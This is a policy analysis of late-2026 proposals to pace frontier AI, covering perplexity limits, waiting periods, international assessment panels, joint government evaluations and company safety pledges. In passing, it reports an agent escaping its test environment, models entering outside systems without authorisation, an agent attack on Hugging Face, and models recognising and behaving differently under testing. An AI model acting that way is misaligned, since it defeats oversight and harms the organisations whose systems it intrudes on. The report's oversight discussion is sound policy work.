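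*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes several steps that Anthropic took immediately. The company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

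### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

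Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, because OpenAI does offer a number to attach a limit to, which most calls for restraint lack.

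The number is perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it on 22 November as a measure that labs could compare and use in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and the passage has n tokens, then:

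perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens in a passage, these multiply to 1/256, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A model that gave each token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

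Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model above and 0.69 for the second. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reported that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics. Small differences in perplexity therefore matter a great deal, and a limit would have to be very exact.

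Perplexity is useful because it is a single number, developers already track it, and it reflects gains from better methods as well as from more hardware. A commentator from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, thought it much better for pacing than a limit on computing power, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

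However, it fits the first half of OpenAI's proposal poorly. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models did this better than humans. A perplexity score alone cannot show how far a model exceeds a human engineer or scientist, so somebody would still have to link each score to abilities that people care about.

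### Anthropic's objections to the yardstick

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and set out three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The main one is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, to teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. A model can gain a great deal at this stage while its loss stays the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reproduces the comparison for four OpenAI models:

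| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, is much more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

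Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values. Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. On that evidence, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies would move money and staff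 to whatever the cap did not cover. Ivanov also doubts that the result applies to the leading labs.

Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to define, and a company could argue about each. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the rivalry between their firms might suggest. In Kaplan's summary, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan offered to collaborate.

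### Where the other developers stand

Anthropic's competitors backed the September essay. Within hours Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, and so did Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter but launched xAI a few months later, which shows how little such an endorsement restrains a company.

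Agreeing on details is likely to be harder. Altman has presented to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out, if it had not already, how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

The clearest opponent in the industry is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who dissented two days before the essay appeared. Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models, so it would lose sales if developers trained less. Parekh writes that the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, both declined the idea, and that the US government then called it a hoax.

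Meta's position is less clear. In a comment on the employees' statement, Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, said AI was progressing faster than society might be ready for. The comment does not commit Meta, which had refused to sign the European code of practice. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, joined other European executives in July 2025 in asking the European Union to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years, though Mistral did sign the code. A firm trying to catch up has little reason to welcome new duties, and Mensch was concerned about the pace of regulation.

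For Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the government's position matters more than what their executives endorse. The companies also have mixed incentives, because they could catch up if American companies slowed down, but a common cap would eventually stop them too.

### How much time would a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of Anthropic's plans. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because pretraining is only one part of the work, and Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay.

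A waiting period does more, because it applies to each new model and slows the feedback by which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
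|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

The effect is modest because a company that cannot yet use its newest model works with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the same model of how AI progress accelerates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses the high uncertainty. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, but they still fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

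A waiting period can affect how much safety work gets done as well as when a capability arrives. During it, safety and security staff can use the newest model while capability researchers cannot. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 people to this work, and what they achieve may matter more than a change of two or three days in a capability's forecast arrival. The most important gap in Amodei's argument is an estimate of how much safety research a month of pacing would yield, which nobody has yet published.

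Critics who want a halt think the proposed slowdowns are far too small. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September plan to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Paul Christiano, formerly head of AI safety at the American testing centre, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Lifland also favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, and believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, but he supports Amodei's first three principles and sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

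Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In his view six weeks is a real sacrifice, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a large sacrifice for one company and still barely slow the field, which is why the proposals depend on rules that bind everyone.

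### Could the companies simply agree among themselves?

Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obvious obstacle is competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and prosecutors could easily challenge a pact between rivals to hold back their products. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by citing the dangers of the AI race would be making a rather similar argument.

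European law is, if anything, more direct. The European Union's treaty lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of forbidden agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas pacing is supposed to make AI safer, and European law allows exemptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But a company would have to enter the agreement first and rely on showing later that it qualified for an exemption.

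Competition law still allows much cooperation. Rivals may jointly ask a legislature for a law, and sharing information about a dangerous flaw carries far less legal risk than agreeing when to train. Pachocki's scheme also has each lab adopt the common limits individually, which may help, though a court could infer an agreement if every lab made its promise conditional on the others. The surest solution is legislation. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies could follow it without making an agreement with each other. Competition law is therefore a good reason for the companies to go to governments, but it doesn't justify doing nothing alone, since a single company can delay its own model without breaking the law.

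### The stance on China

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line" on export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. He also backs three bills to tighten those controls. These two aims conflict, because officials in Beijing could easily conclude that the United States means to keep China behind and is asking them to accept this as a safety measure.

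Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If he wants to gain a year or two, a slowdown by democracies alone could use up the whole lead. Lifland concludes that an international deal is probably unavoidable, and proposes that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious.

Amodei answers that the controls make caution practical, because a country with a longer lead can use some of that time to work on safety. He also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China. This is a coherent plan for a modest slowdown at home, but a much weaker one for bringing China into an agreement, unless Washington is willing at some point to relax the controls in return for limits it can check.

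### Would the leaders gain?

The leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep its competitors from catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. David Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that the concern may be genuine but argues that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who work inside a lab at its invitation are not backed by such penalties. The November principles partly meet this objection because they would let the government block a model,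 but Anthropic's voluntary arrangement does not.

Whether pacing would preserve the current ranking of AI companies depends on its design. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most and give its rivals time to catch up. A fixed cap on capability would have a similar effect, because the company nearest the cap would have to stop first. Costly testing is more likely to protect incumbents. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt small firms until they become serious competitors.

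The companies also point to what they have given up. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its closed test environment. OpenAI also gave its rivals a measure of its progress by publishing its perplexity figures. Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its lead, and that other companies follow its example by copying the safety practices that attract recruits. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The November measures did not alarm investors, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

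OpenAI's proposals are also hard to reconcile with its executives' political donations. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, who called an earlier set of the company's policy ideas "a real improvement". Calvin also pointed to OpenAI executives' donations to Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes strict AI regulation. Brockman, who signed the proposal for limits in November, was among that committee's largest donors. A legislator trying to work out what OpenAI wants could reasonably give more weight to the candidates its president helps fund than to the company's proposals.

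## How do scientists and testing institutes reach a shared view of the risks?

Governments that cannot rely solely on what companies say about the risks need an assessment from people who do not sell the models, preferably one that officials in other countries also accept. Several international groups of scientists now write such assessments, and a network of government institutes tests models jointly.

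Scientists agree on a claim when they have examined the evidence and cannot find a better explanation for it. A government will agree to a shared wording if it can accept the consequences, whatever its officials privately believe. In February 2026 these two kinds of agreement gave different results. More than 100 experts contributed to a report for the New Delhi summit, with sections on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Although the evidence had not weakened, the governments at the summit left misuse and loss of control out of their declaration because they were choosing wording that all of them would sign.

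### Epistemic communities and the climate panel

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts shape international agreements. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas argued that these communities matter most when officials are uncertain, because a government that does not understand a problem cannot work out what its own interests are. In an earlier study of Mediterranean pollution, he found that the countries where ecologists had gained influence in government took the strongest measures.

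Climate scientists reach a shared view through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Governments nominate scientists, and an elected bureau picks the authors. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and the authors must respond to every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 comments. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the authors check that no change contradicts the full report. The authors also use graded terms for probability, such as "likely" for at least 66%.

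Line-by-line approval is slow, and governments can use it to remove awkward facts. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by national income group from a summary, though the charts stayed in the full report. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent for frontier AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project, and the British AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat.

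Outside specialists check early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel whose members come from 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China nominated a panel member, but the United States did not. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The roughly 30 writers accept comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text, so no government or company can remove a sentence.

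They record disagreement within the text. For instance, the section on loss of control cites researchers who consider human extinction plausible and others who think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities. The contributors differ about as widely. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly.

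The writers found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often recognised that they were being tested. The writers judged that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require but were improving in relevant areas.

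The team also issued two shorter Key Updates in late 2025, because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The second, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate and covers a much wider subject. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, considering expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their financial and professional interests, and do not cover military uses of AI. The UN has no power to review or approve their findings.

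Their appointment was still political. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members.

The panel first met in March and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. By July it had its first assessment ready, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous", and no member has to endorse every point.

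Much of the assessment concerns harms that have already occurred, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and chatbots that encourage users' delusions. On frontier models, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that some already fail to. It also concluded that, without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

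When studies conflict, the panel sometimes reports both results. Employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel took this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different groups of workers.

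### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus records agreement on what researchers should study, which is easier to reach than agreement on how large the risks are. Singapore convened the meetings that produced it in April 2025 and May 2026. A steering committee of 14, including the head of the Frontier Model Forum and senior Chinese scientists, led the second edition. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in a personal capacity, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

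The 2025 edition sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also prioritized research on checking the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The contributors list open problems where good practice is still unsettled, especially for groups of interacting agents.

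The Singapore AI Safety Institute says a shared research agenda serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That helps explain how employees of rival American and Chinese companies could all take part. It also shows how limited the agreement is, since a company can support every item on the list without delaying a model.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Signatories at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been much more willing to recommend policy. Bengio and Russell founded the series in 2023 with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Scientists from China and the West have since met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West,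 China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

At the London meeting in April 2026, participants drafted and signed a statement within three days, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes. Three days is too short for outside review on the scale of the larger assessments, and a participant who disagrees can decline to sign.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. The signatories expected that, on current trends, people or groups with minimal capacity and no government backing would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to write these into "a legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone.

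Bengio has a leading role in all four efforts. Russell, Yao and Zhang also advise on the *International AI Safety Report* and sit on the Singapore steering committee. Similar conclusions from the four efforts are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be from four unconnected groups.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Government testers face a more basic difficulty because two laboratories can test the same model and get different results. An international network of institutes, which does not include China, is trying to reduce these differences. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

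The network started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as CADE reported in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs, but it describes the members' joint work quite accurately.

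UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third joint test, in July 2025, and lists participants from every member except the United States. Singapore led the half that tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two anonymised models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and had about 1,200 software tools to use. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgements in each language.

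In English the agents passed about 40% of the time, slightly better than in other languages overall, though the pattern varied by model and type of risk. The best result in any single language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The difference suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but the models, topics and amounts of data also differed, so the institutes could treat it only as tentative evidence.

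The scoring was also uncertain, because the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages. Translation raised a problem that conversational tests do not have. For example, if testers leave the name of a banking tool called "transfer funds" in English, a test in Telugu is partly a test in English, but if they translate the name, they change the tool as well as the language.

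Britain led the other half, which tested hacking. British, Australian and European testers ran the same two sets of challenges on two more models and varied the settings. One model became less accurate as testers raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, while the other hardly changed. Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore disagree about how the models compare, even if neither made a mistake. The models also met faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may have understated their ability.

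In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers choosing tests, drawing out a model's full ability, and recording settings so that others can compare results. The guidance explains how to measure an ability, but governments still have to decide what level is too high. This technical work also involves national interests. NIST (2026) writes that the network's preliminary consensus reflects many of the American centre's efforts, and that the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

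### How far the climate comparison holds

Like the climate panel, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel have authors from many countries, assess existing research, and make no policy recommendations. Unlike the climate panel, they do not have governments approve the text line by line. This protects the authors from political editing, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings, so the delegates in New Delhi could ignore the February report without contradicting anything they had approved.

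Climate scientists also work mostly from evidence that outsiders can inspect. Any university can analyse the published temperature records, and the atmosphere, unlike some AI models, does not behave differently when observed. In AI, the companies hold much of the best evidence. Their staff can correct errors when reviewing a draft, but a reviewer who knows of an alarming unpublished result does not have to mention it. No scientific panel could have warned governments about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 while the two companies that found them kept them private.

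The other large difference is that AI changes much faster. The climate panel takes five to seven years over each full assessment, and the basic physics changes little in that time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July 2026 the UN panel was citing a range of four to seven months. Task length slightly more than triples in a year at the slower rate and grows eightfold at the faster one. The February edition came too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

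More frequent reports would help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups report every six months and publish extra papers on urgent topics. The panel can issue thematic briefs, and it plans to update its first report during the year. But faster reporting leaves less time for careful review, which is much of what distinguishes these documents from informed commentary.

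Haas's concept of an epistemic community only partly fits the field. The IDAIS signatories come closest, since they share a concern about extreme risks and a set of policies. AI researchers as a whole do not share those values, and the joint tests show that even government specialists are still working out common standards of evidence.

### Where the experts disagree

Experts disagree most about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, while more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and models have changed greatly since, so the survey is better evidence of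 how widely opinions ranged than of what researchers believe today.

The same survey shows how much forecasts of timing can depend on the wording of the question. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. For the period to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration. In July 2026, the UN panel placed self-improving agents in the "long-term" future, without giving a date. Two months later Amodei cited self-improvement as a reason to act at once.

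How much weight to give present and future harms is partly a question of values, so better measurements alone cannot settle it. The scientific bodies have largely dealt with this by dividing the work. In 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability and dropped its treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the UN panel took a broader view. Each group thus avoids an argument about priorities, but governments still face it when they allocate money and staff. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

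### Is consensus too cautious?

Critics of consensus documents argue that authors settle on what nobody disputes and leave out the dangers that matter most. The best-known example is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the panel did not think the science could support a number. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues objected in *Science* that year that the search for consensus had hidden a serious possibility from policymakers.

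The criticism applies to the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors chose a subject on which agreement was easy. It applies much less to the IDAIS statement from London, which makes a prediction with a specific date that could turn out to be wrong and demands legislation that many developers would resist. But the IDAIS signatories represent only themselves. A cautious sentence that has survived review by the leading companies and by experts from 29 countries can be more useful to a minister, because opponents will find it harder to dismiss as the view of a faction.

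Authors can also report a danger without agreeing on how likely it is. The climate panel did this for the ice sheets in 2021, when it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and stated separately that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control similarly, describing the scenarios, the abilities an AI system would need and the disagreement about likelihood. They could also state which observations should make readers more or less worried.

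## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Frontier developers have made several sets of voluntary safety promises since 2023. They have usually published the documents they promised, though sometimes late and often with little detail. Outsiders have found much less evidence that the companies kept promises about internal work, such as protecting model weights from theft. Six companies made promises at the White House in September 2026, but the deadlines had not arrived by early December.

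### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are still the most specific promise that developers from several countries have made together. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit, and four joined later. The twenty include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and also Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

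Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds, and say what it would do if a model reached one. Each company also promised, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce enough.

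However, each company sets its own thresholds. One might hold back any model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, while another might hold back only a model that could help the student design a new one. Both could keep their promise while exposing the public to very different levels of risk. Companies may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and they judge that balance themselves.

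In a parallel scheme, companies are asked only to describe what they do. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on it. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies on the same questions, but it does not audit the answers.

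### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took shape quickly. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. He then reportedly drafted the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

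The text has fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These must also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
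2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

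Large companies already use similar layers to control their accounts. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed public rules, while auditors under the accord would check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If a developer decided to review 1% of its agents' activity for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that it did so, but the accord would not require the auditor to assess whether 1% is enough.

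The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

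The dates make the accord easier to check, but mostly for the early steps. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The December item on controls covers only a plan for them, and the January item on the board is only an aim. Companies have to announce only one of the five items, the roadmap, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether they have met the others. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a date.

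### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter requirements, but the lack of a definition is plain from the accord's text.

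A stricter definition already existed when the companies signed. In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners asked that evaluators keep full editorial control over their findings. They also asked that no frontier developer own an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that evaluators' pay not depend on the result. The letter concerned evaluators who work inside a company, but the conditions would suit outside auditors equally well.

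Anthropic's first such arrangement shows that the condition on other business may be hard to meet. On 18 September it announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would evaluate its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The two companies had already announced in December 2025 a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture may still do careful work, and few organisations have enough staff for it. But a firm that earns money when clients adopt a model has a reason to avoid alarming them about it, which is the conflict the letter's signatories wanted to exclude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should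 report.

### The Paris Declaration

Unusually, governments and companies both signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. Government.nl lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Press reports at the time counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration remains open to new signatories.

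The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a shared public repository for them. They also want better arrangements for reporting serious incidents. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, but none of the promises has a date.

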